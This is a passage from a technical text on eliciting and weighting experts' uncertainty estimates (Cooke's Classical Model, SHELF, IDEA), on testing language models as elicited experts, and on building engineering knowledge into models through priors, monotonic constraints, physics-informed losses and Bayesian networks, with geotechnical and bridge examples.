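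The embankment failed under 18.7 feet (5.7 m) of additional fill. The seven experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, about 17% too low. Christian considers this a good result, because stability depends on the total height of the embankment and the new fill was only part of it. But none of the experts' 50% ranges contained 18.7 feet, when three or four should have. The experts also gave a minimum and a maximum, and only three of those ranges contained the answer. Often the minimum-to-maximum range was no wider than the same expert's 50% range. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that the terms "minimum" and "maximum" are "essentially meaningless" unless the engineer attaches a probability to them.

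If seven ranges each had an independent 50% chance of containing the answer, all seven would miss it only once in 128 times. The experts' ranges were not independent, since one unexpected ground condition could have made them all wrong. But 26 people in the audience made estimates for the same ground after much less work, and 16 of their 50% ranges (62%) contained the answer. Christian does not know why the audience did better. Perhaps people who knew they were guessing gave wider ranges.

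Christian concludes, here and in his own Terzaghi Lecture, *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability*, that experts estimate averages and trends well but understate their uncertainty. The mean prediction for the Ballina footing was nearly twice the measured capacity, so it is risky to assume that experts estimate averages well.

Small samples can make engineers overconfident even when they do the statistics correctly. Christian had a computer draw six shear wave velocities at random from a distribution with a mean of 240 m/s and a standard deviation of 24 m/s. The six values had a mean of 223 m/s and a standard deviation of 13.9 m/s. The textbook formula gives a 95% range for the mean of about 209 to 238 m/s, which excludes the true mean, so an engineer with six tests and no other knowledge would have been too sure of her estimate. Baecher lists this trust in small samples among experts' systematic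 errors. Others are ignoring base rates, that is, how common something was before the new evidence came in, and confusing the probability of the data given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

### An elicitation step by step

The best-known method for both questioning and testing experts is the Classical Model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes how to run it.

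An analyst starts by wording the questions. Each should concern a quantity with a definite answer, expressed the way the experts normally think of it. If they think in terms of stiffness, asking them about its inverse, flexibility, makes them convert in their heads as well as judge. One or two engineers then try out the questions and point out anything ambiguous. They cannot serve on the panel afterwards because they have seen the questions.

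The experts next receive a briefing that explains the purpose, the form of the answers and how the analyst will score them. They practise on a few questions, since many good engineers have never stated a percentile. The expert thinks the true value has a 1 in 20 chance of being below her 5th percentile, an even chance of being below her 50th, or median, and a 1 in 20 chance of being above her 95th. Beginners often give a physical limit instead, such as 0% for the 5th percentile of a percentage, which implies a 1 in 20 chance of a negative value.

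Each expert then gives her three percentiles in private, usually in an interview with a facilitator. Some of the questions are test questions, which Cooke calls seed questions. The analyst knows the answers to these or will know them soon, but the experts do not. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane advise at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 real questions.

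If experts discuss the questions in Cooke's method, they usually do so before making their private estimates, to clear up ambiguity. They can disagree on the answer, but they accept in advance whatever result the rule for combining their estimates produces.

To pool the answers, the analyst turns each expert's three numbers into a distribution, with 5% of the probability below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest, spread evenly within each interval. The pooled distribution is a weighted average of these distributions. Averaging the percentiles instead can give badly misleading results. Suppose two engineers estimate the percentage of a bridge's bearings that will need replacing within ten years, and answer 5, 15, 25 and 40, 50, 60. Averaging their percentiles with equal weights gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5, which puts 90% of the probability between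 22.5 and 42.5, although each engineer's own distribution puts less than 17% there.

| Method | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average the percentiles | 22.5 | 32.5 | 42.5 |
| Average the distributions | 6 | 35 | 59 |

The first row assigns 90% confidence to a range that each engineer gave only about a 13% chance of containing the true value. The second row preserves their disagreement. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaging percentiles gave statistically unacceptable ranges in 18 of 33 studies, at the usual 5% significance level.

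### Cooke's calibration score

The test questions show how well each expert's percentiles match reality. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Write these expected shares as p and the observed shares as s. The relative information measures how far apart they are:

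I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

Suppose that of ten true answers, three fall below an engineer's 5th percentile, two in each middle interval and three above her 95th. Then

I = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45) ≈ 1.075 − 0.324 ≈ 0.75.

The test statistic is twice the number of questions times I, so 2 × 10 × 0.75 ≈ 15. For a calibrated expert and many questions, it follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly by chance, which here is about 0.0018. Hanea and Nane use the same expert as an example and put the score at around 10⁻², but their formula gives 0.0018. A rougher check also indicates poor calibration. Six of the ten answers fell outside ranges that should each have had a 90% chance of containing them, and a calibrated engineer would have six or more such misses only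 about once in 7,000 sets of ten.

Small differences between scores mean little. With ten questions, no expert can match the expected shares exactly, and the best possible result, 1/4/4/1, scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who gave the same ranges as someone with that score, but whose medians were exactly right on four questions. The way the method counts ties changed her result to 1/6/2/1 and lowered her score to 0.39. The chi-square approximation is also poor with so few questions. Analysts should read the score as a pass or fail at about 0.05, and perhaps as a warning when it is far below that.

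Very wide ranges lower an expert's calibration score only slightly. If all ten true values fall inside her ranges, five below her medians and five above, she still scores 0.55. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which measures how much narrower a distribution is than an even spread over the plausible range. For a percentage, the answer 5, 50, 95 scores zero, while 5, 15, 25 scores about 1.2. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and she gets no weight if her calibration falls below a chosen threshold. Calibration dominates the product because it varies by factors of thousands within a panel, while information usually varies by much less.

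Most experts do badly on the test. Hanea and Nane show the scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73% are below 0.05. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later applications were statistically accurate. These experts came from many fields, so the figures do not measure engineers specifically, but they suggest that the seven at Boston were not unusual.

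### SHELF and IDEA

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, relies on discussion, whereas Cooke's method uses scores. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) sets out the steps. After training, each expert gives a distribution without knowing what the others think. The experts then explain their reasons, discuss their differences and agree on one distribution for the group. A facilitator skilled in elicitation runs the meeting and shows the experts what their numbers imply as they go.

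*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that experts using SHELF judge what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing their whole discussion. Experts can still disagree, and an engineer can give some weight to a colleague's view without conceding that her own was wrong.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert makes a private estimate, sees the others' answers, discusses them with the group and then makes a second private estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, commonly with equal weights, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

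| | Cooke | SHELF | IDEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts discuss | the questions | their answers | their answers |
| Private estimates | one round | one round | two rounds |
| Final distribution | weighted by test scores | agreed by the group | usually an equal-weight average |
| Test questions | essential | not required | optional |

Discussion is most useful when one engineer knows something the others don't, such as the buried trench that Rustell's engineer remembered. A SHELF discussion can reveal such a fact and Cooke's scores cannot, but SHELF doesn't measure whether the whole group is overconfident. A panel choosing soil parameters could reasonably do both, discussing the evidence as in IDEA and then using test questions to score the second estimates.

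### Levees and dams

Levees and dams fail too rarely for anyone to estimate the probability by counting failures. After Hurricane Katrina, the team assessing the New Orleans defences had to estimate how likely each part was to fail at a given water level. The defences included 135 stretches of levee and wall and 197 gates, pump stations and other special points. Baecher reports that the team had no time to reanalyse them all and drew on old design records, simple reliability calculations and expert opinion. Experts' subjective probabilities were critical to the result.

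*Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process* (Brown and Aspinall, 2004) applies formal elicitation to dams in which seeping water carries soil away from the inside. Engineers cannot readily measure the parameters of this process. *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system* (Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok, 2022) uses Cooke's method on dikes along the Dutch Rhine. Engineers there often feel that the legally prescribed calculations overestimate some failure probabilities, so the paper compares the experts' estimates with the model's. In one of the paper's two approaches, the experts estimated the river discharge that would cause at least one dike to fail.

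It makes sense to ask river engineers what discharge would make a dike fail, because they work with discharges all the time, whereas few have any feel for the difference between a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. An analyst can then use flood statistics to convert the discharge into a yearly probability. However, experts who already think the official model is too pessimistic may let that belief influence their answers. Test questions would reveal this only if they also concerned how much load a dike can take.

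Cooke's two scores have also been used to pool experts' estimates of the failure probability of an existing river levee. The pooled estimate had less variability than the individual estimates, but this does not show that it is closer to the truth. Observing whether this one levee fails would provide little evidence about whether its probability of failing was 1% or 0.1%.

### Performance weights against equal weights

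Experts clearly differ in calibration. The dispute is over whether an analyst can use a dozen test questions to identify the better-calibrated experts reliably enough to improve the answers to the real questions, or should give everyone the same weight.

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights on 33 commissioned studies in various fields from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 when the combinations were scored on the same test questions used to set the weights. That is weak evidence, because a method should do well on the questions used to tune it. The true answers to the studies' real questions rarely become known, so researchers set the weights with some of the test questions and score the result on the rest.

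The results depend on how many questions are held back for testing. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen removed one question at a time and found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended this approach and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none in a later analysis of 40. Cooke objects that removing a single question biases the test against performance weights. In his example, two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. Both experts deserve the same weight, and their combined chance of tails is 50%. If one tail is removed from the record, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's. The combination then gives tails only a 32% chance, and it is scored on how well it predicts the removed tail. Repeated over ten tosses, this makes the combination's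 likelihood about 100 times too low.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored them on the rest, averaging the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, performance weights had about three-quarters of the calibration score of equal weights but twice the information score, and the combined score is the product of the two. An owner who mainly fears a result outside the stated range could therefore choose equal weights. In the San Diego study, equal weights did better at every size of training set.

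For the best single estimate, Colson and Cooke cite a larger analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues. In that analysis, the median of the performance-weighted combination was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. The predictions reused 62 studies in every possible split, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million separate trials would be. The result still agrees with the 26 out of 33.

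More recent work suggests that performance weights are useful but can be over-optimised. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts answering 20 test questions and then 40 new ones. Weights proportional to the experts' scores reduced the error by 13 to 19% compared with equal weights. Cooke's optimised version, which chooses the cut-off that performs best on the test questions, put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and gained little or nothing. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a different way of combining experts on 45 earlier studies. It almost certainly beat equal weights (probability 0.999), but it was much less certain to beat Cooke's weights (0.66). That comparison also removed one question at a time, which was somewhat unfair to Cooke's weights if his objection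 is right.

These results favour weighting experts by score without the optimised cut-off, provided there are enough good test questions. If every expert is badly calibrated, Hanea and Nane recommend equal weights, because weighting by score may let one expert determine the result for being only slightly less wrong than the others.

### Language models as experts

Language models can quickly produce percentiles for any quantity, and researchers have begun to test their calibration as they would a person's. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, and requested a 95% range for each answer. The ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time. Larger models did better (43% for Claude Opus 4.5, against 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5), but longer reasoning did not consistently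 help. These are no longer the newest models, and the questions were not about engineering, but even the best of them were more overconfident than would normally be accepted from a human panel.

The team largely corrected the ranges by using questions whose answers it knew. It used 30% of the questions to measure how far the true values lay from the estimates, relative to the width of the stated range, and then stretched the other ranges to match. Most of them came close to 95% coverage. But stretching a range does not change the estimate itself. On one set of American health questions, the models' median answer was 18% when the true median was 40%. The correction also assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, so a factor learned from health statistics cannot be relied on for estimates of clay strength.

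Other researchers have asked language models for priors on the effects in a statistical model, such as how much a house's price rises with its size. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler and Hellton, 2025) found that the models got the directions of effects right, but that their moderately confident priors were often too narrow and agreed poorly with the data. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (Zou and Liu, 2026) measured whether such priors improve predictions from small samples. With 20 data points, the language model's prior clearly helped on one of four main benchmarks, cutting the error on recent New York housing data by 5.8% compared with the best conventional prior. It helped marginally on two benchmarks and raised the average error on the fourth. On 18 further problems, it helped with six and hurt with four.

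Zou and Liu also hid the names of the inputs. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned the same neutral prior, centred on zero, every time, so whatever it had contributed came from recognising the names. Many of the errors arose because the models reported the effect of each input on its own, rather than its effect with the others held fixed. The same error can arise with soil data, where strength tends to rise with depth partly because density does. A prior that includes the full separate effects of depth and density counts some of the increase twice.

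Asking again does not help much. Errors in Zou and Liu's test had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 between repeated answers, between rewordings and between models from two companies. If n estimates have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ between them, averaging reduces the typical error to

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

times that of one estimate. With ρ = 0.95 and n = 20 this is 0.976, so twenty answers are barely better than one. In the test itself, averaging 20 answers gave no improvement at all. An analyst who treats them as twenty independent experts gets a very narrow prior around the models' shared error, and a narrow prior in the wrong place can outweigh good site data.

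*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's test questions to groups of language models. Weighting the models by their results gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, mainly because it identified unreliable models in the group. When all the models were strong, a simple average was competitive. An engineer can use a language model's range to check for possibilities she has overlooked, provided she writes down her own range first. If she sees the model's figure before giving hers, the two are no longer separate judgements.

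### Signs of a bad elicitation

A facilitator can often spot ranges that are too narrow before anyone knows the true value. If two engineers' 90% ranges do not overlap, at least one must miss the true value, and a panel with several such pairs is overconfident whichever engineer is right. The facilitator can also ask each engineer to imagine that the result was above their 95th percentile and explain how that happened. An engineer who immediately finds a plausible explanation should usually widen their range. A range based only on the scatter in the site's test results is also suspect, because it leaves out systematic errors.

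One person may dominate a discussion without anyone mentioning it. The facilitator can check for this by collecting private estimates before the meeting and keeping them to compare with the later ones. If everyone else has moved to the senior engineer's original figure and nobody can name the argument that changed their mind, the group has probably deferred to rank. Performance weights can also let one person determine the result. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best-scoring weighted combination was identical to a single expert's estimates. That may be the right result, but the client should know that the estimates come from one person rather than a panel.

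Test questions that differ from the real ones are hard to spot because their scores look just as precise. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same subject whose answers will appear soon after the elicitation, such as next month's settlement readings from a similar embankment. They would use past data from a related subject only as a last resort. The form of the question also matters. In studies they cite, experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities vary together. Questions about facts an engineer might remember test her memory and reveal little about how she handles uncertainty.

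There may be no good questions for testing how well an engineer estimates the probability of rare failures. An analyst can check whether her ranges for water pressure inside a dam contain the measured values, but has no set of similar dams with known yearly failure probabilities. It is usually safer to ask her about the pressures and soil strengths and calculate the probability of failure from her answers, because the analyst can later check those answers against measurements.

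## Building engineering knowledge into a model

An engineer can put her knowledge into a model as a probability distribution. She can also choose the inputs, rule out predictions that move in the wrong direction, supply an equation or a complete calculation, or draw a diagram of causes. *AI + Safety* (Agrell, Hafver and colleagues, 2018), written for the assurance company DNV, argues that this help matters most where data are scarce, and gives an example from golf. On Earth, a pitching wedge hits the ball the shortest distance of any club in the bag, but on the Moon it hits the ball farthest because there is almost no air for the ball's backspin to act on. A model fitted to 8,500 shots from a tournament on Earth would therefore recommend the wrong club on the Moon, whereas the equation of flight gives the right one once gravity and air density are changed. The equation doesn't show how much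 players' shots vary, so data are still needed for that.

### Input variables

The engineer first decides which quantities to give the model and in what form. For soft clay, she might supply the net cone resistance instead of the raw reading and the depth, so the model does not have to learn the correction for soil weight from a few dozen tests. This replaces a model f(x) of the raw measurements x with f(g(x)), where g is a calculation she trusts and the data determine only f.

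Converting sensor data into physical quantities helps only if it simplifies the relationship the model has to learn. In *From Grey-Box to Green-Box*, Bradley, Jones and colleagues (2026) predicted the strain in an aircraft wing during flight, first from seven raw sensor channels and then from five physical quantities calculated from them, such as forces and dynamic pressure. A neural network was slightly more accurate with the raw channels. A Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method that attaches a range to each prediction, was also more accurate with the raw channels below about 500 training points. Beyond that, its accuracy deteriorated with the raw channels but stayed steady with the physical quantities. Some raw channels already had a nearly straight-line relationship with strain, so there was little left to simplify.

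Leaving out an input that matters does more harm. *FedAvg-Based CTMC Hazard Model for Federated Bridge Deterioration Assessment* (2026) predicts how fast bridge members deteriorate from their age, the deck area and the distance from the coast, which is presumably included because sea salt corrodes steel. An inland bridge would look well protected even if crews salted its road every winter, and more records of the same three inputs would not correct this.

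An engineer can also decide which inputs a model may combine. *Domain-Informed Genetic Superposition Programming* (2025) builds a formula for the shear strength of fibre-reinforced concrete beams from separate parts that follow physical mechanisms, such as fibres bridging a crack. It uses data from 213 beam tests. Each part is easy to inspect, but a formula built this way may miss an interaction its designer did not allow for.

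### Priors and conflict with the data

A prior can describe any unknown quantity in a model, from a soil property to a coefficient in a regression. In the simplest case the prior is normal, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation τ, and the tests have mean x̄ and standard error s. The posterior mean is then

μ₁ = (μ₀/τ² + x̄/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²),

and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√(1/τ² + 1/s²).

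Suppose an engineer knows a sand from earlier projects and puts its friction angle, φ, at 30° ± 1°. (The friction angle measures how strongly the grains resist sliding over one another.) Four new tests average 26°, with a standard error of 1.5°. The posterior mean is

(30/1² + 26/1.5²) / (1/1² + 1/1.5²) = 41.56 / 1.444 ≈ 28.8°.

With a prior of 30° ± 3°, the combined estimate would have been 26.8°. A standard error of 1.5° from four tests means single tests scatter by about 3°. The ± 3° prior therefore counts as much as one test and the ± 1° prior as much as nine, though an engineer who writes down ± 1° may not realise this.

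If the true angle is 26°, the narrow prior leads the engineer to overestimate the sand's strength, which is unsafe. Strength is proportional to tan φ, and tan 28.8° / tan 26° = 0.550 / 0.488 ≈ 1.13, so her estimate is about 13% too high. With the wider prior, it is about 4% too high. On a long slope of dry sand, the safety factor is tan φ divided by the tangent of the slope angle, so a factor of 1.30 calculated with the narrow prior would really be 1.15. The posterior is also too narrow, with a 95% range of 27.1° to 30.4° that excludes the true value. She would need 27 tests averaging 26° to bring the estimate down to 27°.

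The update formula gives no warning, because the posterior standard deviation depends only on τ and s. It would be exactly as small if the tests had averaged 30°, or 10°. The engineer therefore needs a separate check for prior-data conflict, which asks whether the results would have surprised someone who believed the prior. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) traces this kind of check to the statistician George Box in 1980. Before the tests, the prior implies that their average will follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance τ² + s². The probability of an average at least as far from μ₀ as the observed one, a formula that *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) gives in slightly different notation, is

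p = 2 [1 − Φ(|x̄ − μ₀| / √(τ² + s²))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Prior | Posterior mean | Excess in tan φ if 26° is true | Distance in standard deviations | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° ± 1° | 28.8° | 13% | 2.22 | 0.03 |
| 30° ± 3° | 26.8° | 4% | 1.19 | 0.23 |

At the usual 5% level, the check flags the confident prior but not the wider one. With few tests, it detects only large conflicts. With four tests, it flags the ± 1° prior only if their average differs from 30° by more than 3.5°, and with a single test the difference must exceed 6.2°. For models with many parameters and no such simple formula, *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) measures how far the data move the posterior from the prior and compares that with how far data simulated from the prior would move it.

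A small p doesn't show whether the prior or the test data are wrong. The laboratory may have prepared the samples too loosely, or the earlier projects may have been in a different sand, and the engineer should look into both before changing any numbers. If the tests are sound, *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) recommends a weaker prior, unless there are enough data to overwhelm the original one. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* warns that starting with a prior so wide that no conflict can arise introduces a bias of its own. In practice, such a prior would also discard what the engineer does know.

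She can instead allow for being wrong before the results arrive, by giving half the probability to the ± 1° prior and half to the ± 3° one. Bayes' theorem then shifts weight towards the prior that better predicted the test results. Here the wider prior ends with about three-quarters of the weight, and the combined estimate is 27.3°. If the tests had averaged 30°, the narrow prior would have gained weight. Experts' ranges often turn out too narrow, so using two priors in this way seems a sensible default when the prior would otherwise rest on one person's memory.

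### Constraints on direction

Engineers are often more certain of the direction of an effect than of its size. *Gaussian processes with linear operator inequality constraints* (2019) gives the example of a corroded steel pipeline. All else being equal, the pressure it can withstand falls as the corrosion defect grows and as the diameter increases, and rises with wall thickness and steel strength. For a model f that predicts this pressure and a corrosion depth d, the first rule is ∂f/∂d ≤ 0.

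*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes soft and hard ways of imposing a rule that the output must never fall as an input rises. A soft constraint penalises violations during training, though some may survive. A hard constraint makes them impossible by design. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) explains that a neural network will obey the rule if all its weights are zero or above and its activation functions never decrease. Raising an input then cannot lower any of the sums inside the network, so it cannot lower the output. For an input that should reduce strength, such as corrosion depth, the engineer enters the value with a minus sign.

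Hard constraints can rule out more than the engineer intended. A network with ReLU-type activation functions and no negative weights can only produce curves that keep their slope or get steeper, so it cannot represent a strength that rises and then levels off. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* proves that alternating activation functions that flatten on the left with ones that flatten on the right removes this limit.

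In *Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Regression for the Constitutive Modeling of Concrete*, Li, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a rule helps. Concrete gets stronger when it is squeezed from the sides. A widely used computer model of concrete describes this with empirical formulas that need more than 38 parameters, and different analysts may arrive at noticeably different values for the same concrete. The team replaced those formulas with a Gaussian process fitted to laboratory tests at four confining pressures (7, 14, 20 and 34 MPa). One version had no constraints. In the other, the probability that strength falls as pressure rises had to stay below 2.5% at a set of check points, and the average curve had to rise to a single peak as the concrete sheared and then decline.

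| Confining pressure (MPa) | Error without constraints | Error with constraints | Error without constraints, after adding 8 simulated data sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 8.3% | 11.2% | 3.4% |
| 15 | 3.6% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| 28 | 13.4% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| 39 | 52.0% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| Mean of 23 pressures | 11.6% | 6.7% | 2.7% |

The constraints made little difference at pressures close to those tested but a great deal at 39 MPa, where the unconstrained model predicted that strength would fall as pressure rose. At 6 MPa, just below the lowest tested pressure, they made the prediction somewhat worse, because a rule about the direction of an effect does not determine its size. The comparison is also biased towards the constraints, because at untested pressures Li and colleagues took their reference values from the existing computer model, in which strength already rises with pressure. The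 bias is stronger in the last column, where the extra training data came from that same computer model.

A rule that fixes the direction of a relationship fails where that direction changes. Li and colleagues note that at very high pressures, or under extreme impact, the pores in concrete collapse and the concrete can harden again after its peak. Their second constraint would therefore be false for a bunker wall under blast.

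The FedAvg bridge deterioration model only allows a member's condition to worsen, from good to minor to severe damage. Real inspection records contain many improvements, because crews repair bridges and inspectors disagree. One way to make the records fit the model is to drop the exceptions. *Synthesis of Service Life Prediction for Bridges in Texas* (2025) describes an earlier study of 2,601 Illinois bridges that left out any bridge whose rating had suddenly risen. Leaving these bridges out makes deterioration appear faster than it is if inspectors err in both directions, but slower if owners repair the fastest-deteriorating bridges first. A record of repair dates would let the analyst keep a repaired bridge in the data and measure its deterioration from the date of repair.

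### Physical equations in the training loss

When the engineer knows the governing equation, she can add it to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Kumar gives the usual form for a physics-informed neural network:

L = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − uᵢ)² + λ (1/M) Σ R(zⱼ)² + λ_b L_b.

The first term is the misfit to N measurements uᵢ. R is the residual, the amount by which the network's prediction fails to satisfy the equation, evaluated at M chosen points zⱼ where no measurements are needed. L_b is the misfit to known conditions at the boundaries or the start, such as zero settlement on the first day. The weights λ and λ_b set how much errors in satisfying the equation and these conditions count relative to the misfit to the measurements.

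The clay settlement curve from Kumar's earlier experiment satisfies dS/dt = α(S∞ − S), so the residual is R = dS/dt − α(S∞ − S). If the engineer places the points zⱼ out to year ten, training pushes the network to level off as the clay does. Suppose she supplies a final settlement S∞ of 70 mm when the true value is 100 mm. With a modest λ, the network can follow the two years of readings up to 63 mm and then level off near 70 mm, about 30% too low at year ten. The only sign of the error is that the residual stays at about 15 mm per year (0.5 × 30) during the two years with readings. She will notice this if she plots the residual separately from the total loss. Her value of S∞ conflicts with the readings in the same way that a prior can conflict with test results.

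The equation also constrains the network only over the range where the engineer applies it. Kumar gave a network ten measurements of a damped vibration from the first 0.36 seconds and applied the equation at 30 points over the first second. A network trained on the measurements alone was inaccurate even between them. The physics-informed network reproduced the exact solution up to one second, then drifted, and by two seconds it no longer reproduced the vibration at all. Before relying on a physics-informed network in new conditions, an engineer should check where the training applied the physics.

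Physics-informed networks are also slow to train. For a simple wave problem, Kumar's ordinary numerical solver took 6 milliseconds, while the network took 582 seconds to train and was less accurate. A different starting pulse or soil profile would require retraining. To estimate the ground's stiffness from a measured wave, Kumar recommends first trying a conventional solver written so that a computer can differentiate it. That approach recovered the wave speed to within about 1%, and it satisfies the discretised equation at every step.

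Physics can still help where test results are scattered and structures are sensitive. *A Physics-informed Neural Network Approach for Robust Buckling Load Prediction* (2026) covers thin conical shells, which buckle at much lower loads when they have small imperfections. A network with physics-based inputs and a physics term in its loss produced 95% ranges that contained the measured load in 96.3% of cases, compared with 92.6% for a network trained on data alone. The inputs and the loss term were added together, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them helped.

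Adding physics to a model can improve its prediction ranges, but this depends on the physics being right. The review *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) points out that built-in physics narrows the ranges by excluding implausible predictions, but that this can leave them "dangerously miscalibrated" where the physics no longer holds. Most of the studies it covers give a single figure with no range, and very few examine whether the added physics improved or worsened the ranges.

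### Learned corrections to a physics-based model

Engineers usually have a calculation already, and it is usually somewhat wrong. They can keep it and train a model on its errors:

y(x) = m(x) + δ(x) + ε.

Here m is the physics-based model, δ is the correction, which the learned model fits to the differences between measurements and m, and ε is measurement noise.

Bradley and colleagues applied this to the Tamar Bridge, which links Devon and Cornwall. Its deck moves lengthwise as the temperature changes, mainly because its cables expand and contract. The physics-based part was a straight line relating movement to temperature, fitted to the first 500 readings. The record runs from September to January, so a model trained on the early part has to predict movement in colder weather than its training data covers. The team measured error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is no better than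 always predicting the average.

The model combining the straight line with a Gaussian process correction reached an error below 30 after training on the first 10% of the record, while a Gaussian process alone needed 30%. To reach an error below 10, the combined model needed 70% of the record, and the Gaussian process alone needed 30%. With between 40% and 60% of the record, the added physics made the predictions worse.

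Bradley and colleagues attribute this to oversimplified physics. The real relationship between temperature and movement is not quite linear, and subtracting a straight line may have left a remainder that was harder to learn than the original curve. When they repeated the test with neural networks, the corrected version reached every level of accuracy with less data, so the harm depended on the learning method as well as the simplified physics. Because they chose examples in which physics was already known to help, a failure among them is more informative than the successes.

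On the same bridge, they tested a more specific piece of knowledge. Strong winds from the north or south appear to lift the deck, and its acceleration then grows with roughly the square of the wind speed. They added a switch to the Gaussian process so that it used this quadratic form only when the wind was both strong and across the bridge, and they trained it on winds below 30 miles per hour. It predicted better than the ordinary version at every amount of training data from 100 to 1,000 points, so more readings of light wind evidently could not replace knowledge of how strong wind affects the deck. The switch also made training slower and increased the number of settings to learn from the data from three to eleven.

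An engineer should check how a model's correction behaves outside its data before relying on the corrected model there. A standard Gaussian process correction fades to zero, leaving the engineer's original calculation and its errors. A ReLU network's correction may keep growing, as the ReLU settlement prediction did. The Gaussian process is usually safer, but on screen a prediction that has reverted to the uncorrected calculation looks the same as one backed by plenty of data.

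### Bayesian networks with expert-drawn links

Some knowledge concerns what causes what. In a Bayesian network, an engineer draws each uncertain quantity as a node and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The joint probability is then the product of each node's probability given its direct causes:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | causes of xᵢ).

A network for a railway cutting might link three nodes in a chain, from a blocked drain to high water pressure to a slip. Suppose the engineer judges that 20% of drains are blocked, that water pressure is high in 70% of cuttings with a blocked drain and 10% of the others, and that the chance of a slip is 30% with high pressure and 2% without. The network then gives an overall chance of a slip of 8.2%. If a slip occurs, the probability that the drain was blocked rises from 20% to 53%. Clearing every drain would reduce the chance of a slip to 4.8%.

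The last of these figures depends on the arrows. Agrell and colleagues stress the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between predicting from observations and predicting the result of an action. A model fitted to past records might find that cuttings with new fences slip more often, because the owner fences off the cuttings it is worried about, but removing the fences would not make them safer. *Understanding Deterioration Random Effects for Causal Discovery in Infrastructure Management* (2026) points out that common measures of how important each input is to a learned model also pick out inputs that vary with the outcome without separating causes from coincidences.

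Omitting an arrow from a Bayesian network can do as much harm as entering a wrong probability. Suppose an engineer gives a slope a 5% chance of deep movement and draws cracked ground and a tilted fence as two separate signs of it, each with a 60% chance of appearing if the slope is moving and 10% if it isn't. One sign raises the probability of movement to 24%, and both together raise it to 65%. But dry summers shrink clay, which can both crack the ground and tilt the fence. In the extreme case where the two signs always appear together, the second adds no information, and the probability should stay at 24%.

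*Understanding Deterioration Random Effects for Causal Discovery in Infrastructure Management* instead uses an algorithm to infer the causal diagram's arrows from data. This could reveal a link that the engineer overlooked, but the method relies on statistical assumptions, and rare failures provide little data. An engineer can treat a disagreement between her diagram and the inferred one as a reason to look at particular structures.

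### From published cases to Network Rail's slopes

Network Rail, which runs Britain's railways, owns about 191,000 earthworks, many of them Victorian. It knows the height and angle of most slopes, but often has no measurements of soil strength or water pressure. Trinidad González, Briggs and colleagues (2023) therefore fitted a model to slopes elsewhere and applied it to Network Rail's clay cuttings, as they describe in *Evaluating the likelihood of slope failure in ageing earthworks using Bayesian updating*.

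They used 95 published case histories, of which 54 had failed, covering sands as well as clays and natural slopes as well as embankments and cuttings. The model is a logistic regression,

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₆x₆,

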